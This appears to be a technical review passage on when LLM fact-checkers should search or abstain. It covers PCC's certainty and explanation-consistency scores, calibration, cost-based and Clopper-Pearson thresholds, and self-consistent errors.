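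The claim about the architect depends on several facts, and the model may get different ones wrong in different explanations. The system passes the claim to a search agent, a program in which a language model writes queries, reads the results and decides what to look up next. To establish that the claim is false, the agent would have to find that Jørn Utzon designed the opera house and was born in Copenhagen, and that Hans Christian Andersen wrote the story and was born in Odense.

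### Accuracy against other fact-checkers

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of claims. The first was a sample of 187 claims from SciFact, a dataset of claims that experts wrote from biomedical research abstracts. The second was a sample of 190 claims from the hardest part of HoVer, where each claim requires four linked pieces of evidence. The third was FELM-WK. The researchers removed SciFact claims labeled "not enough information", so all the claims were true or false. The table gives the F1 scores with GPT-4o.

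| System | SciFact: true | SciFact: false | FELM-WK: true | FELM-WK: false | HoVer: true | HoVer: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SAFE | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| FIRE | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| PCC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

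PCC scored highest in every column. Its lead over FIRE was largest on HoVer, where it scored 0.76 against 0.66 for false claims and 0.52 against 0.39 for true ones. SAFE also beat FIRE on HoVer, but trailed PCC by 0.08 on both labels. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison between PCC and FIRE on four other models (GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and Mistral 7B). Across all five models, PCC was ahead in 27 of 30 comparisons, counting each label separately.

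The smaller gains could be due to chance. An accuracy of 70% on 187 claims has a standard error of more than three percentage points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so PCC's lead of 0.03 on true SciFact claims is weak evidence by itself. The repeated wins are more convincing, but they are not 30 independent tests because every model judged the same claims.

On FELM-WK, the F1 scores for the four rival systems match those in Xie and colleagues' earlier paper to two decimal places. This suggests that Wang and colleagues reused the figures instead of running the systems again. If so, part of PCC's lead could come from changes in the hosted models or search results between the two studies. The lead is small in any case. GPT-4o without search had scored 0.77 and 0.65 on this set, 0.02 and 0.03 below PCC.

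PCC also sends its most difficult claims to a search agent that FIRE lacks. Such an agent should help most on claims like HoVer's four-step ones, so PCC's gain on HoVer may come as much from better searching as from better decisions about when to search.

Wang and colleagues gave PCC the same search module as FIRE, so that only the signal for starting a search differed. PCC still had the higher average F1 on SciFact, FELM-WK and FacTool-QA with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This is the paper's best evidence that the certainty and consistency scores are a better trigger than the model's own judgement, but the experiment did not include HoVer.

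Weak models seem to be particularly poor at judging when to search. With GPT-3.5-turbo on FELM-WK, FIRE's F1 for false claims was 0.23 and PCC's was 0.66. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.65 and 0.68. If this pattern continues, PCC's advantage over FIRE may be small with today's models, which are newer than any in the study.

The paper presents efficiency as one of the method's main advantages, but it reports no search counts or costs and doesn't say how many claims took each route. It also doesn't give the accuracy of the verdicts that the system accepted without searching. A user would need that figure most, because no later step can correct those verdicts.

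### Calibration of the separate and combined scores

The paper's main claim about confidence is that PCC is better calibrated than the alternatives. PCC has a lower ECE than verbal confidence in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of claims. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, for example, the ECE is 0.129 for PCC and 0.235 for verbal confidence.

Wang and colleagues also write that PCC has the lowest ECE "across nearly all settings", but in their table it is the lowest of the four signals in only five of the 15 combinations. Explanation consistency alone is lowest in nine, and certainty alone in one. Averaging the published figures over the five models gives the following ECEs.

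| Signal | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.313 | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.339 |
| Certainty alone | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.390 | 0.321 |
| Explanation consistency alone | 0.212 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.231 |
| PCC | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.274 | 0.230 |

Adding certainty to consistency made almost no difference overall. It helped slightly on SciFact and FELM-WK and hurt on HoVer. Certainty alone beat verbal confidence in only eight of the 15 combinations. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from the explanations.

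Some of PCC's reduction in ECE may come from lower scores. The harmonic mean of two scores is never above their plain average, and these models were mostly overconfident, so almost any method that lowered their scores would reduce ECE. Temperature scaling would do so with one adjustable parameter, but Wang and colleagues compared PCC only with scores that had not been rescaled. PCC's average ECE of 0.23 is still too high to treat its score as the probability that a verdict is correct.

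It is also unclear which version of certainty the calibration test used. The main text uses a margin, but an appendix applies a logistic function to the gap between two log-probabilities, which gives the more likely label's share of their combined probability. The choice affects ECE. When the two labels are equally likely, the verdict should be right about half the time, which matches the share of 0.5 but not the margin of 0.

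Ranking matters more than calibration for deciding when to search. Wang and colleagues report that PCC had a higher AUROC than verbal confidence in every case except GPT-4o on SciFact, but they don't report whether the differences are statistically significant.

### A contradiction over which search works better

The two scores are more useful than a single confidence score if they also show what kind of search a claim needs. Wang and colleagues tested this on the claims in the two mixed cases by comparing a search aimed at the model's specific doubt with a deep search. The table gives the average F1 over both labels, as the paper's own table does.

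| Scores | Type of search | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High certainty, low consistency | Targeted | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| High certainty, low consistency | Deep | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Low certainty, high consistency | Targeted | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Low certainty, high consistency | Deep | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

When certainty is high and consistency is low, the targeted search performs best on all three sets. This supports building a query from two contradictory explanations.

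The results for low certainty with high consistency are harder to interpret because the text and the table are inconsistent. In the text, Wang and colleagues write that deep search beats targeted search on all three datasets, with 0.65 against 0.61 on SciFact and 0.52 against 0.46 on HoVer. The table reverses these scores, putting targeted search ahead on both. Only on FELM-WK is deep search ahead in both the text and the table.

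Either the table or the text must be wrong. If the table is right, targeted search wins five of the six comparisons, and there is little sign that the two cases need different kinds of search. If the text is right, the two cases do need different kinds, but the system uses the wrong one for claims with low certainty and high consistency, which it sends to a targeted search. The paper doesn't report how many claims fell into each case, so the differences could also be noise.

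### Weak points in the formulas

Setting certainty to 1 whenever the top two tokens share a label is harmless if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.98 and "true" 0.01, but it overstates certainty when the probability is spread across both labels. For example, if "True" has 0.36, "true" has 0.33 and "False" has 0.31, the verdict counts as fully certain because the top two tokens both mean "True", although the margin between the labels' total probabilities is only 0.38.

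Moving only 0.03 of the probability from "true" to "False" then gives the top two tokens different labels, and certainty drops from 1 to 0.32. The rule can also give full certainty when the other label is more likely. With 0.22 on "True" and 0.21 on "true", against 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 on three spellings of "False", certainty is 1 even though the "False" spellings together have 57% of the probability. Using the margin every time would solve these problems.

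A less obvious flaw in the consistency formula is that vague explanations can score high because they don't contradict one another. Wang and colleagues give an example of a hedging model that should score low. Assuming the Sydney claim is true, it writes that "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital due to its prominence". Assuming the claim is false, it writes that "Canberra is the capital, though Sydney is culturally significant". Both sentences can be true at once, so an NLI model should find little contradiction, and the formula should give a high score instead.

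The formula doesn't distinguish agreement from irrelevance because it counts anything short of a contradiction as consistent. Suppose the NLI model gives a pair of explanations probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The pair contributes 0.95 to consistency, almost as much as if the two explanations had stated the same fact. SelfCheckGPT's NLI score ignores the neutral class, so it would give the pair an uninformative contradiction probability of 0.5. The certainty measure offers some protection, since a model that produces vague explanations may also have low certainty in its verdict. If its certainty is high, however, the system will count the vague explanations as consistent and accept the verdict without a search.

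Consistency also depends on how willing the model is to reject a false assumption. A model may know that Australia's capital is Canberra but still follow the instructions and write one explanation arguing for Sydney and another arguing against it. The two contradict each other, so the system runs an unnecessary search. A model that has learned the wrong capital may name Sydney under both assumptions and, as with the negation test, pass without triggering a search.

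### Whether a search will help

FIRE and PCC both search when confidence is low, on the assumption that this is when searching helps most. But a low score means that the current verdict may be wrong, not that a search would correct it. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, write the ideal rule in terms of the benefit:

search if expected quality with search − expected quality without it > cost of searching

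Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right about one claim and an 80% chance of being right about another. A search would raise the first chance to only 52%, because the web has almost nothing on that claim, but would raise the second to 97%. A system that searches only when confidence is below 0.7 would search for the first claim, gaining 2 percentage points, and skip the second, where it would have gained 17.

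Sah and colleagues measured how closely confidence tracks this benefit in question answering rather than fact-checking. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 3,000 questions with and without retrieved passages. Low verbal confidence predicted which answers retrieval would improve only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.628.

One system retrieved passages only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. Its answers had an average word-overlap score of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. It fetched 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens, because the model had to produce an answer and a confidence estimate before the system could decide whether to retrieve. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the results did not differ significantly from always retrieving.

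Choosing well when to search can't explain all of that gain. In one of the two combinations where the system significantly outperformed constant retrieval, it skipped retrieval for only 1.2% of the questions. That could raise the average score by at most 0.012, but the score rose by 0.034, so something else about the set-up must have helped.

Better calibration doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) collected three models' answers to multi-step questions, first without evidence and then after each of three batches of passages. A rule accepted an answer if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise fetched the next batch. Chhikara ran the rule on the stored answers twice, once with the raw stated confidence and once with a calibrated version.

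Calibration made the accepted answers more accurate in every case, by up to 41 percentage points, but largely because the rule accepted fewer answers. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two question sets, GPT-OSS-120B made an average of 1.2 retrievals with raw confidence and 2.6 with calibrated confidence. The share of all questions that received a correct, accepted answer fell from 45.6% to 28.9%. The model got 61.7% right when it read all three batches every time and always answered, though Chhikara built the batches to include the passages that contained the answer, and a real search engine might not return them.

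Chhikara also found that a calibration can stop helping as a search continues. A correction based on answers given without evidence still helped after one or two batches of evidence, but after three it made the ECE of all three models worse than it was with uncorrected confidence. A system that searches repeatedly therefore needs separate labelled examples for verdicts with and without evidence.

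On simple questions, a retrieval trigger that needs few model calls can do about as well as one that needs many. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, all with Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, the model answered 61.0% of questions correctly when it always retrieved and 63.6% when it never did. Retrieving only when the highest token entropy in the answer was large gave 65.0%, with retrieval on about one question in five. Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages or models, got 65.6% but made at least 28 model calls per question, compared with 1.2 for the entropy method.

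On some multi-step questions, the search method mattered more than the trigger. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset, the entropy trigger with a single retrieval got 37.6% right, while IRCoT, which retrieves again after each unfinished step of reasoning, got 45.4%. This is consistent with PCC's gain on HoVer coming partly from its search agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also describes systems that search when a question concerns a little-known person or thing, rather than when the model's confidence is low.

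Good evidence helps only if the model uses it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real fact-checking claims. They asked seven models for repeated verdicts without evidence, then showed them accurate evidence for the claims they had got wrong. When a verdict had been wrong in every run, the evidence corrected it only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek-v3 corrected 41% of these errors, compared with 67% of its errors on claims where its verdict had varied. A system that searches only when verdicts disagree would not have looked for evidence on the consistently wrong claims.

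Searching for every claim is not automatically the safe choice, because misleading results can overturn a correct verdict. Sun and colleagues also showed the models altered evidence that pointed to the wrong verdict, and it overturned between 28% and 70% of the verdicts that had been right in every run. This is a worst case, since real search results are seldom all false.

### Fixed thresholds and missing log-probabilities

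Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects. If a model gives nearly every verdict a certainty above 0.95, for example, a threshold of 0.7 classes almost every claim as high-certainty, and only consistency can trigger a search. They chose the thresholds from the distribution of scores, but they don't report the values or say whether they used separate claims to choose them. Anyone applying the method to a new model would have to choose new thresholds, preferably using labelled claims.

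The other limit they acknowledge is that PCC needs token log-probabilities. In their tests, they had to reach the Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI service because the standard interface didn't provide them. Access has since become harder. Sah and colleagues got no usable log-probabilities from any of their three models in July 2026, though the intermediary service they used may have removed them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that log-probabilities are available for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two newer models, even on Vertex AI.

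OpenAI also restricts access to log-probabilities. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series that says reasoning models don't support them. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by turning reasoning off, but not when also requiring the answer in a fixed format. This workaround suits PCC's certainty prompt, which asks only for a label, but the resulting score applies to a verdict reached without reasoning.

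Explanation consistency needs only text, so it still works when a model's probabilities are unavailable. Since it accounted for nearly all of PCC's improvement in calibration, a fact-checker might lose little by using it alone. Another option could be to replace certainty with agreement among repeated verdicts, though this would require more model calls. Wang and colleagues didn't test either version as a trigger for searching.

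## Setting the threshold for accepting a verdict or abstaining

Using a confidence score to decide whether to accept a verdict requires a threshold, and a few results are not enough to choose one reliably. In the earlier table of eight claims, a threshold of 0.95 accepts two verdicts, and both are right. But a checker that was wrong half the time would also get both right in a quarter of such tests, so this result is very weak evidence of how the threshold would perform on the next hundred claims.

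*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) points out that choosing a threshold by intuition, or by accuracy on a sample, doesn't guarantee any error rate among accepted answers. This applies to PCC's fixed thresholds too. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found that informal abstention rules exceeded the user's error limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. An engineer can instead calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and checks, or from the highest error rate that users will tolerate.

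### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a check

Suppose a wrong verdict costs a publisher $100 and a human check costs $5. If a verdict has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $100. That is $3 when p is 0.97, which is less than the cost of a check, and $10 when p is 0.90, which is more. The two costs are equal at 0.95. In general:

accept if p > 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error)

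In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold minimises expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. The idea dates back to a 1970 rule by C. K. Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities for every case. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

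A consistent bias matters because it shifts the threshold. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 0.10, verdicts at a threshold of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time. Accepting one has an expected cost of $15, three times the cost of a check. A method that is well calibrated on one set of questions may also be poorly calibrated on another. The method of Abbasli and colleagues was well calibrated for GPT-4o on trivia but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions.

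The threshold can also differ between labels. If calling a false claim true costs $100, calling a true claim false costs $50, and checking a claim costs $5, the thresholds are 0.95 for "true" and 0.90 for "false". Abdaljalil and colleagues also assume that wrongly supporting a scientific claim does more harm than wrongly refuting one, but instead of setting separate thresholds, their system refutes a claim if the evidence contradicts any essential part and supports it only if the evidence backs every essential part. They also treat abstention as free. Under the cost rule, if checks were free and always correct, it would be worth checking every claim that was less than certain, so a working system needs a realistic cost for abstaining.

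So far, the check has always given the right answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the threshold for a checker that makes mistakes:

accept if p > accuracy of the checker − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error)

If the human checker is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. A web search that costs $0.50 and leads to the right verdict 85% of the time gives a threshold of 0.845. For a verdict with a 0.87 chance of being right, the expected cost is $13 for accepting it, $15.50 for searching and $8 for asking the human, so the system should skip the search and ask the human. This example assumes that each checker's accuracy is the same on every claim, but claims that are hard for the model may also be hard for the checker. For that reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* recommends looking at the output of the whole system, including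 whoever receives the declined cases.

Few studies estimate the costs of a review and an error from a real business. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did so for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They calculated the cost of a review from the time it took and the reviewer's hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.36. A calibrated true/false verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so at these costs a review would never be worth paying for.

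Bachar and colleagues used a stricter formula, which penalizes every error the system misses and also rewards every error it catches. This counts each error twice and raises the break-even probability to 0.68. The best thresholds on their validation data were near 0.5. A small change in the formula can therefore matter as much as the quality of the confidence score.

Having a program apply the threshold is safer than leaving the decision to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical prediction for that kind of case, and each model then chose whether to act on its own answer or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as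 much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%, GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected cost in 76% of cases. More reasoning raised this to 87%, but a program that compares the stated accuracy with the threshold would make that choice every time.

### Certifying an error rate

Many organisations can't estimate how much harm a wrong verdict would do, but they can say what error rate they would accept. Badshah and colleagues start from that rate and look for thresholds that keep errors among accepted verdicts below it. Their method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it needs a calibration set, a set of cases with known answers.

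The calculation uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on an error rate given a sample. If a threshold accepts m calibration verdicts and w of them are wrong, the bound is the value of R that solves:

probability of w or fewer errors in m verdicts, if the error rate is R = 0.05

If the real error rate were higher than R, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the real error rate is no higher than R.

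With no errors, the left side is (1 − R)^m. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, the engineer needs 0.95^m to be at most 0.05. This requires at least 59 accepted calibration verdicts, all correct, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% requires 299, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For the two correct verdicts at the start of this section, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

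Meeting a 5% error limit takes 59 calibration verdicts if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are wrong. With larger samples, the upper bound on the error rate gets closer to the observed rate. If a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration verdicts, about 178 can be wrong under a 20% limit.

Before labelling hundreds of claims, it is worth checking that the limit is achievable. Even a perfect confidence score, which put every wrong verdict below every right one, would have to abstain on a minimum share of claims:

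minimum abstention = (error rate without abstaining − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

Kotte uses this formula as a feasibility test. If a fact-checker is wrong on 30% of claims and the limit on errors among accepted verdicts is 5%, it has to abstain on at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of claims. A real score ranks some wrong verdicts above right ones, so the fact-checker has to abstain on more than that.

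### One threshold before searching and one after

Badshah and colleagues use the bound to set the two thresholds in their rule for judging another model's answers, one for verdicts from memory and one for verdicts after a search. The calibration has four steps:

1. For every calibration case, the judge gives a true/false verdict from memory, and the program records the entropy of the two labels' probabilities as its uncertainty.
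2. The program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and records a new verdict and a new uncertainty.
3. For each possible pair of thresholds, the program counts how many verdicts the system would accept, before or after searching, and how many of those are wrong.
4. Among the pairs whose Clopper-Pearson bound is within the limit, it picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

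The tests used 2,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search-engine queries), PopQA (which includes many little-known subjects) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each of 100 random splits used half the cases for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the share of cases on which Qwen3-14B gave an accepted verdict when judging Qwen3-8B's answers.

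| Questions | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 15% | Limit 20% | Limit 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 56% | 81% | 99% |

The average error rate on the test halves was at or below the limit for every judge, answering model and question set. But with a 5% limit, which is still high for published fact-checks, the system abstained on most cases in all four sets. The stronger answers from Llama-3.1-70B were harder to judge. With a 20% limit, no judge could accept more than 53% of its HotpotQA cases.

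Searching greatly increased coverage. With a 20% limit and no searching, Qwen3-14B could accept only 14% of the Natural Questions cases and 15% of the PopQA cases in the table. But with Qwen3-8B as the judge, 14% to 29% of searches increased uncertainty, depending on the question set.

Badshah and colleagues also ran the search prompt without any search results, and this control raises doubts about how much of the gain came from the evidence. On HotpotQA, with Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% limit, coverage was 5% from memory alone, 57% with the empty search prompt and 74% with real results. They write that the controls without retrieval reached at most 7%, which is true of a plain second look, but their own table shows 57% for the empty prompt. Most of the gain here came from changing the prompt, which takes far fewer resources than searching.

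The thresholds may also trigger more searches than necessary. On TriviaQA with a 20% limit, the system accepted about 45% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts without a search, compared with 9% of Qwen3-4B's. Yet it could have accepted Qwen3-14B's verdicts in 84% or 87% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers, without any searches. The calibration procedure maximises the number of accepted verdicts without accounting for how many searches they require. Someone who pays for each search could probably find a pair of thresholds that needs far fewer.

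### Correcting for the choice among many thresholds

The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for a threshold chosen before looking at the calibration results. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold performed well by chance. With 1,000 calibration cases, there can be up to a million pairs of thresholds to try.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried. With a million pairs, each must pass at 0.00000005 instead of 0.05. Certifying a 5% error rate then takes 328 accepted verdicts without a mistake instead of 59. The table shows how this affected coverage when Qwen3-8B was both the answering model and the judge.

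| Questions | Limit 10%, uncorrected | Limit 10%, corrected | Limit 20%, uncorrected | Limit 20%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to the coverage figures in the previous table. They argue that the correction is much too cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and that the coverage that could properly be certified is closer to the uncorrected figures. That is plausible, since the measured error rates stayed within the limit. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds in the same way to verify claims, but it offers no guarantee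 and relies on results from held-out data.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which an earlier method, which also scans every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, exceeds its error limit. With 25 calibration examples and a 20% limit, its error rate was 20.8%. Their safer method certifies a strict threshold on separate data and then loosens it by a limited amount. On TriviaQA, with the same limit, it accepted between 0.4% and 39% of answers from four Qwen models, while the earlier method accepted between 35% and 64%.

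Trying fewer thresholds makes the correction smaller. Dong and Shinnou fix a short list of thresholds in advance and divide the 5% among them. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 5% error rate takes 117 verdicts without a mistake. Their proof depends on this division, but their published pseudocode omits it and tries every observed score, so anyone who copies the code would lose the guarantee.

Kotte avoids the division by testing thresholds in a fixed order. The program starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The weakness is that the strictest thresholds accept the fewest verdicts. If the first threshold accepts only 40 calibration verdicts, the program can't certify a 5% error rate even if all 40 are right, and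 it stops there. The first threshold has to accept at least 59.

### Limits of the guarantee

The certified rate is an average over all accepted verdicts and does not guarantee that any one of them is correct. A system can therefore meet its error limit without making the best decision on each claim. Suppose it accepts 900 verdicts, of which 2% are wrong, and another 100 close to the threshold, of which 30% are wrong. The total is 48 errors in 1,000, which meets a 5% limit. But with the costs used earlier, accepting each of the last 100 verdicts has an expected cost of $30, while checking it costs $5, so under the cost rule all 100 should be checked.

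The average error rate can also hide a difference between the two stages. If 25% of 400 verdicts accepted from memory are wrong and 10% of 600 accepted after a search are wrong, the overall error rate is 16%. The system as a whole meets a 20% limit, but the verdicts accepted from memory do not.

The 95% confidence refers to the choice of calibration set. If many engineers each labelled their own random sample and followed a valid procedure, at most about one in twenty would get a threshold with an error rate above the limit. Badshah and colleagues report error rates averaged over their 100 splits, which don't show how often a single split exceeded it.

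A poor confidence score reduces coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. When Badshah and colleagues replaced entropy with a score from a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict its own errors, coverage on PopQA with a 5% limit rose from 0% to 71%. Fewer labels also reduce coverage. With 200 calibration cases instead of 1,000, coverage on HotpotQA with a 20% limit fell from 74% to 55%.

Wrong labels are more serious because the bound applies to errors as judged by the labels, even if the labels are wrong. In this study, a small language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. When answers had to match the reference's exact wording to count as correct, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions fell from 56% to zero at a 15% error limit. A fact-checker's calibration labels would have to come from people who had checked the claims.

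The guarantee also assumes that new claims come from the same source as the calibration claims. Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset on other datasets where the model's overall error rate was above the limit, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the limit. A new model or task requires a new calibration.

Changes in search results seem to do less damage. About three months after the first searches, Badshah and colleagues repeated them for two of the question sets. Fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, regardless of order, but the error rates stayed below the limit with the old thresholds. However, the questions were about settled facts, and changes in pages about breaking news could matter more.

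### An agent that decides when to abstain

Yang tested selective fact-checking on actual claims, but without a calibrated threshold. The GPT-5.4 agent can search the web and two databases of academic papers, and run code, for up to eight rounds before it returns a verdict or "uncertain". No formula or cutoff determines when the evidence is too weak for a verdict. The model makes that judgment, so its threshold is as hard to know as those that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured.

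The agent gave a verdict on 93.7% of 95 claims from fields such as science, history and medicine (its coverage), and 97.8% of those verdicts were correct (its selective accuracy). The table shows the published percentages as counts and compares the agent with the same model using plain web search or no tools.

| System | Verdicts given | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can abstain | 89 | 87 | 2 | 6 |
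| Plain web search | 95 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| No tools | 95 | 92 | 3 | 0 |

Abstaining on six claims therefore removed no errors overall. Plain search made only two mistakes, so it must have judged at least four of those six claims correctly. If checking each declined claim costs $5 and each error costs $100, the agent's results would cost $230 and those of plain search $200.

These claims were too easy to be a good test of abstention. GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 95 right without any tools, which left very few errors for abstention to prevent. The sample is also too small to show that either system's error rate is at most 5%. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 6.9% for two errors in 89 verdicts and 6.5% for two in 95.

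Five of the six abstentions involved ordinary web pages rather than stronger sources, which Yang interprets as caution about weak evidence. But the agent also relied on ordinary web pages for most of its other claims, and it rated the sources itself. A fairer comparison would let plain search abstain on the six claims where its confidence was lowest. If those included both its mistakes, it would have been right on all 89 remaining claims.

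## Wrong verdicts that the model repeats with confidence

A threshold catches only errors that score below it, so it misses a wrong verdict that the model repeats in every sample with a certainty near 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors. In the paper's test, a model answers a question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and an NLI model finds that all 16 answers mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. Any other wrong answer is an inconsistent error.

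The number of samples affects which errors count as consistently repeated. A model that gives the wrong verdict on a claim 99% of the time has an 86% chance of giving it in all 15 of 15 samples, but that chance falls to 21% if the model gives the wrong verdict 90% of the time. With three samples, a model that guesses randomly between two labels will give the wrong one all three times on an average of one claim in eight.

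Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes were self-consistent, which repeated sampling can't reveal.

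Some of the self-consistent errors that remain in larger models may come from mistakes in the test's reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time will be marked as consistently wrong, and increasing its size won't fix that. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their correctness labels by hand and disagreed with only one, but they were checking the grading, so the reference answers could still contain mistakes.

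### How well the signals find these errors

To compare the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built a test set for each. The two sets have the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC of four signals for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
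| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. Its drop is largely due to Tan and colleagues selecting these errors because their answers did not vary. If all of these errors have an entropy of exactly zero, and so do 92% of the right answers, then no error looks less certain than a right answer. When each error is paired with each right answer, 92% of the pairs tie. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 0.92/2, or 0.46.

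The other drops are more informative because Tan and colleagues did not use those signals to select the errors. P(True), the model's check of its own answer, still found some self-consistent errors but was far from reliable. The classifier did best, but its AUROC fell to 0.73 when Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia and tested it on science.

An ordinary test set contains both kinds of error, so a signal's AUROC on it is roughly the average of its scores on the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. Semantic entropy would score about 0.75 if 30% of this model's errors were self-consistent and about 0.63 if 60% were, even though it would be no worse at finding either kind. A confidence signal can therefore look weaker on a better model because that model no longer makes the easily detected errors.

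### When a majority vote lowers accuracy

Voting favours whichever verdict the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority verdict of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority verdict is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 2% of the time with 101.

On claims of the second type, at least nine of 11 samples give the wrong verdict in about 12% of runs and the right one in about 0.6%, so when nine or more agree, they are wrong about 95% of the time. Agreement works as a confidence signal only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on most claims, and the votes on a single claim don't show whether that is true for that claim.

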